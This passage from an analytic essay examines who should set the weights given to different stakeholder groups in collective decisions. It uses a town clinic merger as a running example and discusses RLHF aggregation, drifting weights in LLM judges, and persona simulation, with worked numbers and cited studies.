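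The same weights could easily produce disagreement about other programmes. Suppose two programmes are identical except that the first scores 0.1 higher on physical functioning and the second scores 0.1 higher on social relationships. The first ranks higher under patients' and payers' weights, while the second ranks higher under those of partners, professionals and policy makers. Islam and colleagues ask whether one perspective should prevail or analysts should average them, but leave the question open.

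In *Design of a multiple criteria decision analysis framework*, researchers in the Spanish region of Murcia (Sánchez-Martínez, Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues, 2024) asked 35 health professionals and 494 members of the public to divide 100 points among criteria for judging new technologies. Counting every respondent equally would have given the public 93% of the influence. The researchers wanted to combine two different kinds of judgement, so they gave each group half the weight, which made one professional count as much as 14 members of the public.

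In this case, the choice between weighting the groups equally and pooling their responses changed little. Professionals gave economic impact 18.5 points and the public gave it about 14, the only significant difference among the five main categories. Equal weighting gives it about 16 points, and pooling would give it about 14. Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues suspect that respondents tended to spread their points evenly, which could make the groups look more alike than they are.

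### Simulated patients and taxpayers

A language model prompted to answer as a patient with severe arthritis has no more experience of arthritis than a healthy person reading a description of it. The main argument for using patients' values is that patients know what the illness is like, so it doesn't apply to the simulation. The model may still come close to patients' answers, because its training text probably includes patients' own accounts, and hearing such accounts moved the public's values towards patients' values. But the text probably also includes healthy people's fears about illness, which could lead the model to underestimate how well people adapt.

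Researchers could test this by comparing simulated valuations with real patients' answers to the same time trade-off questions. The test would be hardest for rare and severe conditions, where simulation is most tempting. If a condition affects one person in 5,000, finding 200 patients by screening would mean screening about a million people, while a programmer can create 200 personas with the condition in a few minutes. But there may be few real answers to compare with the simulated ones.

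The argument that taxpayers should have a say because they pay doesn't transfer to simulations either. A simulated taxpayer doesn't pay, and a model could accurately predict a representative sample's answers without giving those people any influence over the decision. NICE rejected a value set based on real interviews because of doubts about its data and modelling, so a simulated one should have to pass checks at least as strict.

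Simulation makes it easier to isolate the effect of choosing one group over another. When NICE changed its value set, the respondents, questionnaire, method and statistical model all changed at once. With simulation, a designer can keep the AI model, the question and the scoring fixed and change only the group being simulated. Any consistent difference in the output then comes from the change of group. This would show how the AI model represents patients and the public, but the designer would still have to ask them to find out whether they really differ in that way.

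The agencies' practice of separating questions would also suit simulated perspectives. In the clinic example, "How bad would a 40 km journey be for you?" asks about a person's own life, while "How much should the town pay to spare patients the journey?" asks about priorities. Regular patients know most about the first, and taxpayers have a strong claim to a say in the second. A single support figure for each group mixes the two answers, just as it mixes forecasts with values. The council could instead publish each group's answers to both questions before combining them, as the Norwegian researchers did with their outcome weights. It may not need a simulation for the question about the journey, since the town of 1,000 has only 80 regular patients and the council could ask them directly.

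## Who should set the weights

A council that asks its patients directly still has to decide how much their answers count, and it may not be the right body to decide. If it consults the town using an outside company's software, six parties could set the weights, and each has a claim to do so and a conflict of interest.

| Who sets the weights | Claim to authority | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
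| Developer of the software | Knows how weights change the output | Wants settings that sell and attract no blame |
| Deploying organisation (the council) | Answers to residents for the decision | Saves money if the merger goes ahead |
| User (a resident running the tool) | Knows what question they want answered | Can choose weights that give the answer they want |
| Regulator | Has a legal mandate and can treat all towns alike | Has its own budget to protect, and companies lobby it |
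| Represented groups | Live with the result and know their own circumstances | Each gains by raising its own weight |
| Citizens' assembly | Resembles the public and has no election to win | Most members share the majority's interests |

In practice, the developer often sets the weights by default. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) that a small number of people usually make the important design choices in AI systems. Software that averages its personas' answers has weights even if the customer never sees a setting for them. Technical knowledge helps the developer predict what a set of weights will do, but not decide how much a patient's view should count. The developer could therefore require the customer to enter the weights before the software shows any totals.

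A user's claim to set the weights depends on who has to live with the result. A resident who runs the tool to explore the debate can reasonably try any weights. But if that resident's weights settled the merger, one person would be deciding for 999 others.

A regulator can publish one rule and apply it everywhere, as NICE does for medicines. Being outside the town protects it from local pressure, but it still has its own financial limits, such as NICE's cap on the total extra weight for severe illness.

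A citizens' assembly is a panel of people, selected by lottery, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. In a town of 1,000, a simple lottery for 50 seats would give regular patients four seats on average, and about 35% of the time it would pick no health professionals. Quotas would prevent such gaps, but quotas that matched population shares would still give 45 seats to people who rarely use the clinic and help to pay for it. Assemblies can also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and often have room for only 100 to 200 people, according to *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). A small town could more easily justify that expense for a rule covering many decisions than for the clinic alone.

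### Practitioners who chose a jury

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, leaves the choice to practitioners, the people who build or run a system. The researchers argue that practitioners are responsible for deciding openly whose views their software follows. In their experiment, each moderator filled twelve jury seats for an imaginary social media platform by choosing the jurors' race, gender and political affiliation. The researchers could analyse 16 of the juries.

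The juries reversed about 14% of a standard classifier's decisions, and tended to do so on contested comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed about those comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest. Some of the reversals may be due to the software rather than the choice of jurors, because the jury system predicts each annotator's rating separately and the standard classifier doesn't.

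The moderators' reasons resembled the arguments for different kinds of weights. Thirteen of the 16 wanted diversity or equal representation. Ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted, which is close to weighting by stakes, and seven considered which groups had relevant experience or knowledge. This suggests that practitioners take the choice seriously when asked to make it. But the platform was imaginary, so the moderators had no advertisers to please and no costs to cut, whereas a council might be choosing weights for a decision about merging its clinic, which would save it money.

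Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a practitioner could deliberately exclude a relevant group, and that a company could use the jury to avoid blame for its decisions. They recommend publishing each jury's make-up and releasing a public version of the tool that lets anyone try other juries. They compare the debate this would allow to a Batson challenge, in which a party to an American court case objects that a juror was removed on impermissible grounds.

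Their software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. Suppose a jury on the merger has eleven people who rarely use the clinic and one regular patient, and average support is 57%. Giving patients two more seats lowers support to exactly 50%, and giving them three more lowers it to 47%, which reverses the decision. A resident who objects to the jury can then argue about whether patients deserve four of the twelve seats, which is easier to discuss than a general complaint of bias.

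### A food charity that asked its stakeholders

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people involved in a service choose the weights. The service was 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend where each donation should go. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves driving, while sending it to poorer areas may help people who need it more.

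The researchers built a model of each participant's judgement. Participants first chose between two possible recipients at a time, who differed in features such as travel time and local poverty. Software used these choices to infer how much each feature mattered to each participant. Most participants then wrote explicit scoring rules, which gave a second model. The 15 people who completed every stage picked the model that represented them better.

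For each donation, every participant's model ranks the eligible organisations. The system combines the rankings using the Borda rule. Staff see the top twelve and how each group ranked them, then make the final choice.

All but one participant thought that a group's influence should depend on its role. The researchers averaged the participants' proposed shares and divided each group's votes equally among its members. The last column below gives the result for each member.

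| Group | Participants' models | Share of votes | Votes per model, out of 100 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

Participants gave staff the most weight because staff run the service and know all of it. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the least weight or tied them for least, because donors' role ends when they hand over the food. Evidently, not every group tried to maximise its own power. But the groups shared a purpose and had little to lose, unlike patients who could lose their clinic.

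The people who ate the food had no votes, and staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Lee and colleagues explain that, for privacy reasons, the charity had no contact details for these clients, who generally knew nothing about how the service worked. If stakes had determined the weights, the clients would probably have had the largest share.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. It spread them more evenly than staff had, lowering the Gini index from 68 to 42 on a scale where 100 is the most unequal. The typical recipient was in a poorer area, and the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. These results support using the algorithm, but they do not show that 46% was a good share for staff, because the researchers compared the algorithm only with past human choices and random ones.

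Later researchers have treated WeBuildAI as a model to build on. *The Right to AI* (2025) includes it in a review of whether participation in nine projects influenced AI systems or was mostly symbolic, and lists its outcome as prototype algorithms. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using WeBuildAI's voting method in systems built from many contributors' models. The researchers did not try this, and they ran their own systems centrally. They mention that such systems could weight decisions by contribution, which would favour those with the most resources to contribute.

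### Who weights the proposals?

Letting groups choose the weights leads to a regress, because their proposals will usually differ and combining them requires weights. WeBuildAI weighted every participant's proposal equally when averaging them, so the number of people the researchers recruited from each group affected the result. Suppose the three groups in the town propose these weights.

| Proposal from | Rarely use the clinic | Regular patients | Health professionals | Average support for the merger |
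|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who rarely use the clinic | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 56% |
| Regular patients | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 40% |
| Health professionals | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 52% |

Average support is 49% if the three proposals count equally and 55% if each counts in proportion to its group's share of the population. The council could ask the groups which method to use, but it would then need to weight those answers too.

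A formula can make the regress harder to see. Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose a score for how seriously an AI system threatens democracy. Seven groups, including technical experts, industry and affected communities, say how much each kind of risk matters to them. The framework then gives each group k a number,

uₖ = αₖ log p(θ* | stakeholder k) + βₖ · expertiseₖ + γₖ · impactₖ

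and converts these numbers into weights:

wₖ = exp(uₖ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The first term of uₖ measures how well the scoring model fits the group's view. The other two reward expertise and exposure to harm. Sahoo and Chhawacharia set α to 1 for every group and let β range from 0.5 to 1.5 and γ from 0.8 to 2.0, with γ highest for affected communities.

Different coefficients within these ranges can reverse which group gets more weight. Suppose the first term is the same for every group, experts score 1 for expertise and 0 for impact, and affected communities score the reverse. If experts have a β of 0.5 and affected communities have a γ of 2.0, the communities get e^1.5 (about 4.5) times the experts' weight. If β is 1.5 and γ is 1.0, the communities get about 0.6 times the experts' weight. Both choices fit the stated limits as long as the other groups' γ is lower. Someone also has to decide how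 to score expertise and impact.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia accept that such choices are political and argue that writing them down lets people contest them. If the groups disagree too much, the framework requires them to discuss their reasons and shows how other weights would change the score. If they still can't agree, the most protective assessment from directly affected communities prevails. This rule may be a good one, but it gives one side the final say and didn't come from the groups' proposals. The framework hasn't been tested yet, though Sahoo and Chhawacharia plan to try it on past cases.

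*A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (Waggoner, 2026) has the same difficulty. It combines different groups' priorities into a single test of AI systems by multiplying each group's priorities by an importance weight. That weight could reflect population or "institutional priority", and whoever runs the test still has to choose between them.

### Averaging until the groups agree

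Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner (1981) proposed ending the regress by using the groups' proposed weights to average the proposals themselves. Each group treats the weights it proposed as a measure of how much it respects each group's judgement, including its own. It then replaces its proposal with an average of all three, using those weights, and the groups repeat the process. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) describes the same repeated averaging in earlier work by Morris DeGroot.

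People who rarely use the clinic start by giving themselves 0.6. After one round, they give themselves 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. The groups then average the new proposals, still using their original measures of respect, and repeat the process. Each cell lists the weights for people who rarely use the clinic, regular patients and health professionals, in that order.

| Proposal from | At first | After one round | After two rounds | In the limit |
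|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who rarely use the clinic | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.44, 0.32, 0.24 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.25 | 0.33, 0.42, 0.25 |
| Regular patients | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.48, 0.24 | 0.31, 0.44, 0.25 | 0.33, 0.42, 0.25 |
| Health professionals | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.28, 0.44, 0.28 | 0.31, 0.43, 0.26 | 0.33, 0.42, 0.25 |

If the council uses the final weights to average the three original proposals, it gets the same weights back, so it has no further question about how to weight the proposals. This also gives a quick way to calculate the weights. If a is the final weight of people who rarely use the clinic, then a = 0.6a + 0.2(1 − a), so a is 1/3. If c is the professionals' weight, then c = 0.4c + 0.2(1 − c), so c is 1/4. Patients get the remaining 5/12, the largest share, because professionals gave patients as much weight as they gave themselves. With these weights, average support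 for the merger is 48%.

The method also handles split groups better than a simple average of proposals. If patients split into two groups that made the same proposal, a simple average would count that proposal twice. Under repeated averaging, the patients' total weight would stay at 5/12, as long as every group divided its weight for patients between the two new groups.

But the method works only if the groups respect one another at least a little. If patients and people who rarely use the clinic each gave themselves all the weight, neither would ever move. If only the patients did so, they would end up with all of it, because the other groups would keep moving towards them. Milder exaggeration would also help them. If patients claimed 0.8 instead of 0.6 and gave the other groups 0.1 each, their final weight would rise from 0.42 to 0.59. The method therefore relies on honest answers, even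 though groups can gain by exaggerating.

It also assumes that discussion is over. *Optimal Opinion Control* (2014) explains that Lehrer and Wagner start from the point where more discussion would change nobody's mind. They present the averaging as a calculation on fixed measures of respect, not as a description of people gradually persuading one another. If a group learned something that changed its respect for another group, the calculation would have to start again.

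*Optimal Opinion Control* adds that the numbers in such models can represent either respect for someone's competence or their power. Patients might respect professionals' forecasts without giving them any authority over the decision. A group that claims 0.6 of the power does not necessarily trust its own judgement three times as much as anyone else's. Using the proposals as measures of respect therefore confuses respect with power.

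*Consensual decision-making among epistemic peers* (Hartmann, Martini and Sprenger, 2009) uses the method to defend equal weights among people who regard one another as equally good judges. *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect* (Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan, 2012) concludes that the method has trouble producing rational agreement about unknown facts but is promising for disagreements that aren't factual. Disagreement over the weights for the merger is largely not factual, which counts in the method's favour. But someone still has to decide which groups take part, and villagers who depend on the clinic get no weight if they are left out, however many times the others average.

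### Public reasons, early commitment and a right to appeal

Another way to end the regress is to agree on a fair procedure. Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, to decide how much weight each group gets. They hope this will stop technical arguments from overriding public input.

Someone must still choose the council's members. A lottery with population quotas gives every resident an equal chance of a seat. This favours the majority at first, but members can persuade one another. Patients with four of the 50 seats could win a vote for stakes weights if they convinced 22 others. Participants in NICE's public dialogue similarly changed their minds when they learned what new treatments displace.

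Openly selfish arguments are harder to make when people must give their reasons in public. A taxpayer can't easily tell an assembly that patients should count for less because they oppose the merger. The taxpayer needs a reason that would also apply to parents if the town considered closing a school. People can still find respectable reasons for selfish preferences, and confident speakers may still dominate. Sahoo and Chhawacharia list domination by well-organised groups among the problems they haven't solved.

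The assembly should also fix the weights before anyone runs the simulation, and publish them in a dated record that outsiders can check. If the same weights apply to all closures of local services, residents have less reason to choose weights selfishly. Someone who rarely uses the clinic may depend on the bus or the school, so they can't be sure whether stakes weights will help or hurt them in the long run. But the clinic's patients can still predict that stakes weights will help them this time, so using the same weights for all closures does less to discourage selfish choices if the assembly meets while the merger is pending.

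Fixed weights can also lock in a mistake, so people need a right to contest them. But those who lose have the strongest motive to appeal, and if every appeal could reopen the weights, committing to them early would achieve little. One solution is to let a successful appeal change the current result only if the council made an error, such as leaving out the villagers or miscounting the patients. If a resident instead persuades the appeal body that patients deserve ten times the weight of others rather than twenty, the rule would change for later decisions. That limit is harder to accept when the current decision is irreversible, as closing a clinic may be, so the council might delay such decisions until both kinds of appeal have been heard. An independent body should hear them, because the council has a financial interest in the merger.

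### Whether the losing side accepts the result

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate when they are on the losing side. Fulay and colleagues tested whether seeing other people's reasons encourages it. They recruited 181 American online workers to vote on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Every participant then saw each decision go against them.

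About half the participants first used a display of other people's predicted views, with recordings and excerpts in which those people described relevant experiences. Separately, about half had an earlier interview with an AI about their own lives and opinions. Among people who had no interview, the display had these effects, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Effect of the display | p-value |
|---|---|---|
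| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | below 0.001 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.06 |

The display improved understanding and trust more clearly than it improved willingness to comply, the outcome closest to consent. It had no clear effect on participants' support for the policies, so their increased trust in the decision was not simply a result of coming to agree with it.

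The interview made people feel more heard, but it also reduced the display's effect on trust from 0.71 to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and reacted more strongly to losing. One interviewee said that a favourable decision showed the organisers must have listened, but that a failed proposal would have left them feeling unheard. Consulting people more deeply may therefore make a disappointing decision more damaging.

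High trust in a process does not show that the process deserves it. Fulay and colleagues selected the people in each display so that most appeared to oppose the participant. Trust rose even though the votes had not determined the decision. A council could similarly use moving recordings of patients to make residents trust weights it had chosen to suit itself.

The experiment also didn't test whether people accept unequal weights. Its participants lost to what looked like a majority. In the town, 57% of residents favour the merger, so if stakes weights block it, the losing side will know it was the majority. Those residents may be much less willing to accept the result, even if an assembly gave good reasons for the weights in advance.

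Openness can also reduce trust. One volunteer in WeBuildAI saw that the charity's staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair, because many people had built it together, but she trusted the charity less. Hiding the staff's priorities would have protected her trust but denied her the chance to object.

### Simulated groups and the problem of authorisation

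An assembly can decide how much weight patients get, but that doesn't give a model permission to speak for them. If patients elected a delegate to the council, they could tell her what to say and replace her if she said something else, but nobody elected the persona of a regular patient and no patient can dismiss it. Patients could also boycott a consultation they thought was a sham, whereas a persona will normally answer whatever the council asks.

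Accuracy doesn't remove this objection. In WeBuildAI, an employee of a recipient organisation had two models of his judgement. The one that software learned from his choices predicted 90% of his new answers, and the one he wrote himself predicted 76%. He chose the one he wrote because he thought policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case reactions. The right to make that choice is part of authorising a representative. Eight other participants left before choosing between models, yet the final test still used the models learned from their answers. They had agreed to take part in the study but never confirmed that those models represented them.

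Jury learning is further from authorisation, because it uses annotators' paid ratings of some comments to predict their votes on others. A persona prompt is further still, because it may not be based on any identifiable person's answers, and the people it describes may not know it exists.

How much this matters depends on how the council uses the output. A newspaper doesn't need permission to forecast how patients will vote, and a council doesn't need permission to use a simulation to find objections it has overlooked. The problem arises when the council treats the simulated answers as the patients' own say in the decision. In that case, increasing the patients' weight from 8% to 42% gives the model more influence over the outcome in the patients' name, without giving the patients any more power.

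A council could ask a patients' association to approve the persona, but the association may not speak for patients who never joined. Sahoo and Chhawacharia admit that they have no clear method for identifying a community's legitimate representatives. Individual consent avoids this problem. Fulay and colleagues' system predicted each interviewed person's support for a policy with 82% accuracy, and people who used the display could correct its prediction about them. The council could likewise let patients confirm or change the answers attributed to them before counting any, and leave out those who refused to take part.

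## Weights that nobody chose

Even if a council lets an assembly set the weights, publishes them and applies them exactly, the result may reflect different weights. Some of the influence each viewpoint has comes from how the software was trained, before the council buys it. Influence can also shift each time a model scores or summarises something, and if one group is simulated poorly, part of its weight can go to another group.

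### Pooled ratings in training

When annotators disagree, RLHF implicitly combines their views by the Borda rule, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the data, such as whether an annotator is a regular patient.

The standard scoring model predicts that answer a will beat answer b with probability

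σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and r is an answer's score. Training adjusts the scores until the wins that the model predicts for each answer equal the wins that annotators gave it. If every pair comes up equally often, an answer with more wins must end up with a higher score, so the scores rank the answers by win rate, as the Borda rule does. Nothing in the scores records whose choices produced the wins.

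Suppose annotators compare three pieces of advice about the clinic: merge it, keep it as it is, or keep it with shorter hours. Sixty percent rank merging first, keeping second and shorter hours third. The other 40% rank keeping first, shorter hours second and merging third. Merging wins 60% of its comparisons. Keeping wins 40% of the time against merging and every time against shorter hours, an average of 70%. Keeping therefore gets the highest score, even though most annotators prefer merging.

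| Annotators who prefer merging | Pairs compared | Share who prefer keeping to merging | Share implied by the scores | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | All equally often | 40% | 58% | Keep |
| 70% | All equally often | 30% | 46% | Merge |
| 60% | 80% merging against keeping, 10% each for the others | 40% | 43% | Merge |

The second row differs from the first because the developer recruited different people, which would change any vote. The third row has the same people and opinions as the first, and only the mix of comparisons differs. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, warns that real projects may oversample long or controversial answers and show different pairs to different annotators. The result may then not match the Borda count or any other recognised voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every training objective of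 this kind implicitly defines a collective decision rule, so developers adopt one even if they never think about voting.

Training can also give less weight to people with stronger preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that RLHF averages people's preferences in this way when the data are normally distributed. In the simplest case, a single comparison, each person's weight is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that they pick a given answer. Someone who picks merging 60% of the time has a weight of 0.24, and someone who picks keeping 95% of the time has a weight of 0.0475. On the model's scale, the second preference is about seven times as strong as the first, but it counts only 1.4 times as much after weighting. If regular patients feel strongly because they have the most to lose, training reduces their influence, while weighting by stakes would increase it.

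Other routine decisions have similar effects. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites experiments in which the annotators' demographics, the rating scale and how disagreements were handled all changed how the trained model behaved. Whether such effects are errors depends on why the developer consulted annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that annotators may stand in for the designers, provide evidence about some fact, or have their own right to decide what counts as harmful. A developer can reasonably drop annotators who often disagree with the designers if they were meant as stand-ins, but not if they have a right to decide, because dropping them takes away their say.

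### Drifting weights in model judges

Each annotator's influence on a model is fixed once training ends, but a model that judges other models' work can change its implicit weights from one answer to the next. Developers often use such judges to score answers during training. To give one score to an answer that has to suit several people, the judge must estimate how satisfied each person would be and give each person a weight.

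In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded each of 60 travel plans for groups of two, three, five or eight people in 55 ways without changing its content, for example by turning paragraphs into lists. One group consisted of a photographer, a person with limited mobility and a person with a tight schedule. Changing only the order in which the plan discussed them moved one judge's score from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10. Another judge's scores ranged from 3.5 to 8.3.

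To isolate the weights, the researchers had one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, give a satisfaction score and a weight for each traveller. They then calculated how far each plan's score moved because its weights differed from their average across the rewordings. With eight travellers, the drifting weights moved scores by 14% of their spread (standard deviation) on average, and by 38% at the 95th percentile. With two travellers, the figures were 3% and 11%. This is one of the larger shifts, from a plan for five people:

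| Traveller | Satisfaction, out of 10 | Average weight | Weight for this wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.126 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.139 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.228 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.251 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.255 | 0.200 |
| **Plan's score** | | 4.4 | 3.7 |

The plan served travellers 3 and 4 badly, and this wording happened to give them more weight, so the score fell by 0.7 points.

Drifting weights caused only 2% to 7% of the total variance in scores, and changes in the satisfaction scores caused much more. The measurements cover only one judge, which had to state its weights. A judge that gives just an overall score may behave differently.

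### When drift matters

Zheng and colleagues derive a formula that shows when drifting weights do the most damage. Let wᵢ be the intended weight of person i and uᵢ that person's true satisfaction. The judge makes an error ηᵢ in the weight and δᵢ in the satisfaction, plus a leftover error ε, so its score is

Σᵢ (wᵢ + ηᵢ)(uᵢ + δᵢ) + ε

If the three kinds of error are independent and average zero, and the errors in satisfaction are also independent of one another, the variance of the score is

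Σᵢ wᵢ² Var(δᵢ) + Var(Σᵢ ηᵢuᵢ) + Σᵢ Var(ηᵢ)Var(δᵢ) + Var(ε)

The first term comes from misjudging satisfaction and the second from drifting weights. The third arises when both errors affect the same person. If all n weights are equally prone to drift, the second term becomes

n² / (n − 1) × Var(η) × Var(u)

where Var(u) measures how much satisfaction differs between people. Suppose a judge scores the merger for two groups whose satisfaction is 0.2 and 0.8, and each weight typically drifts by 0.05. The score then typically moves by 0.03. If both groups' satisfaction were 0.5, the same drift would change nothing, because moving weight between equally satisfied groups leaves the average alone. Drift therefore matters most when a decision divides people.

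Adding groups makes the problem worse only if the drift doesn't shrink as the weights do. With eight groups, half at 0.2 and half at 0.8, a drift of 0.05 per weight moves the score by about 0.045. But the average weight is now a quarter of what it was, and if the drift shrinks by the same proportion, the score moves by only 0.011.

Running the judge many times and averaging the scores would remove random drift. Zheng and colleagues point out that the average would still reflect the judge's typical weights, which may not be the ones the designer intended.

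### Setting the weights before scoring

Their solution, DecompR, fixes the weights before the judge sees any plan and then estimates each person's satisfaction separately. It aims to give more weight to people who would sacrifice more, meaning those for whom the shared plan falls furthest short of a plan made for them alone. Calculating that sacrifice would be expensive, so the software instead estimates how difficult each person's needs are to meet, based on their strict requirements, their preferences and any conflicts with other people. Person i's difficulty score dᵢ becomes a weight:

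wᵢ = exp(dᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(dⱼ / τ)

A small τ concentrates the weight on the people who are hardest to satisfy, and a large τ makes the weights nearly equal. The table shows the researchers' example with three travellers, where τ is 2, and adds the result for τ = 5, the value they used in training.

| Traveller | Difficulty | Satisfaction | Equal weight | Weight, τ = 2 | Weight, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
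| A | 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| B | 1 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| C | 3 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| **Plan's score** | | | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Any fixed weights would stop the drift, including equal ones. When the judge chose the weights, the variance caused by rewording was 58% higher with eight travellers than with two. The increase was 20% with equal weights and 18% with DecompR's, so the stability results support fixing the weights but not choosing DecompR's in particular.

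Models trained with DecompR also produced better plans than models trained on a judge's single score. A measure of group satisfaction rose from 6.50 to 7.07, and a measure of fairness from 46.4 to 49.8. But DecompR also scored each traveller separately and checked facts with software tools. The researchers didn't train a model using the same method but equal weights, so the gains may have little to do with sacrifice.

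Weighting by sacrifice is a moral choice, closely related to weighting by how much a decision affects people. The weights also depend on what each person would have had alone. A resident whose ideal is a private doctor on call loses more from any shared plan than a neighbour who expects little, and it isn't obvious that the first resident should count for more. Another problem is that the shortcut gives more weight to someone who lists six requirements than to someone with the same needs who mentions two. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their weights "may not be uniquely correct", but their method at least lets people see and dispute them.

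### Summaries that leave people out

A summary gives some views more space than others and can omit a view entirely, even though it has no numerical weights. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected written opinions from 3,000 Americans on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Language models summarised them, and 4,500 participants judged the summaries, partly on how well they represented people's opinions. The researchers trained a smaller model on these judgements to rate summaries from an individual's point of view, then used it to evaluate 18 language models.

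In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the models' summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. The summaries also depended on the order of the opinions the models received, so two councils could enter the same comments in different orders and get summaries with different emphases. Most ratings of the summaries came from a trained model, although the paper reports that this model's ratings were closer to people's than those of general-purpose language models.

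A summary meant to show the range of views fails if it leaves out a minority, but one meant to show how common each view is fails only if it gives the minority less than its share.

### Whose side models take on regulations

US federal agencies must invite and consider public comments when they propose a rule. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million of these comments for *DOCKET*. They asked five language models how the proposed rules in 558 cases should change, and compared the models' claims with those of real commenters. When a model and a commenter addressed the same point, the researchers recorded whether the two took the same side. The table shows how often they did.

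| Model | Labour unions | Industry | Labour unions, with personas | Industry, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 59% | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48% | 60% | 47% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 61% | 68% | 56% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 44% | 44% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 55% | 36% | 45% |

Agreement with labour was lower than with industry in every case. The gap for GPT-5 was small, and the labour figures are less certain because unions made few of the comments. The comparison also covers only the 21% to 33% of the models' claims that addressed a point a commenter had made.

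Part of the gap between labour and the other groups comes from the kinds of argument that models make most often. About three quarters of labour's claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. Agreement was lower on safety for every group, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that this explains about half of the gap.

Other people also tend to disagree with labour. When the researchers matched real comments from different cases, commenters agreed with labour 14% of the time and with other groups 23% to 36% of the time. The researchers suggest in the main text that models side against labour even more than people do, but conclude in the appendix that they don't. The best test would compare models with people commenting on the same rules, but the researchers had only six such human comparisons involving labour. The evidence therefore shows that the models' output consistently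 tilts against labour, but not that the models introduced this tilt rather than reflecting the public's views.

Counting how often a group's claims appear would miss this tilt. Among the real claims that models reproduced, each group's share was within a few percent of what chance would predict. But the same model argued both for and against a third of labour's claims, twice the rate for other groups. A summary could therefore include labour's arguments in proportion and still contradict them more often than it contradicts industry's.

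### Seven personas with a seventh each

Spangher and colleagues also had each model write as seven personas: industry, labour, advocacy group, expert, government, law firm and individual. They pooled the results and gave each persona a nominal weight of one seventh, because this was the simplest to interpret. But they didn't limit how many claims a persona could make. Individuals and advocacy groups typically produced 10 to 20 claims per case, and law firms 15 to 30. If the law firm wrote 30 claims and the other six personas wrote 15 each, the law firm would supply a quarter of the pool instead of a seventh.

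The researchers describe three alternatives. The first is to weight personas by their share of real commenters, which would give individuals about 60% of the weight. The second is to vary the weights by provision, according to who commented on it. The third is to have every persona write the same number of claims, which would make the weights equal in practice. The best choice depends on whether the agency wants to hear every kind of objection or to learn what most commenters think.

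None of these options would make a persona more accurate. Personas changed the GPT models' agreement with labour by at most five points, and the models' arguments were still mainly about procedure. Giving the labour persona more weight would therefore add more procedural arguments attributed to labour. Giving GPT-5 facts from other public comments helped more than personas did. The share of its claims that real commenters also made rose from 18% to 25%.

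### How simulation errors move weight

The same thing can happen with numerical weights. In the clinic example, 20% of regular patients favour the merger, and average support under the stakes weights is 35%. If 45% of the model's simulated patients favour it instead, average support rises to 51%, a majority, even though the published weights haven't changed.

The error has the same effect as moving 62.5% of the patients' weight to people who rarely use the clinic. Mixing 37.5% of the patients' true view with 62.5% of the other group's view gives the same 45% figure (0.375 × 20% + 0.625 × 60% = 45%).

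| | Published weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely use the clinic | 0.357 | 0.754 |
| Regular patients | 0.635 | 0.238 |
| Health professionals | 0.008 | 0.008 |

Applying the effective weights to the groups' true opinions also gives 51%. The council has announced that a patient counts twenty times as much as someone who rarely uses the clinic, but in effect a patient counts about 3.6 times as much.

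Stereotyping moves weight the other way. If the model exaggerated the patients' opposition and put their support at 10%, the total would fall to 28%, as though patients had a weight of 0.79.

### Which groups models simulate worst

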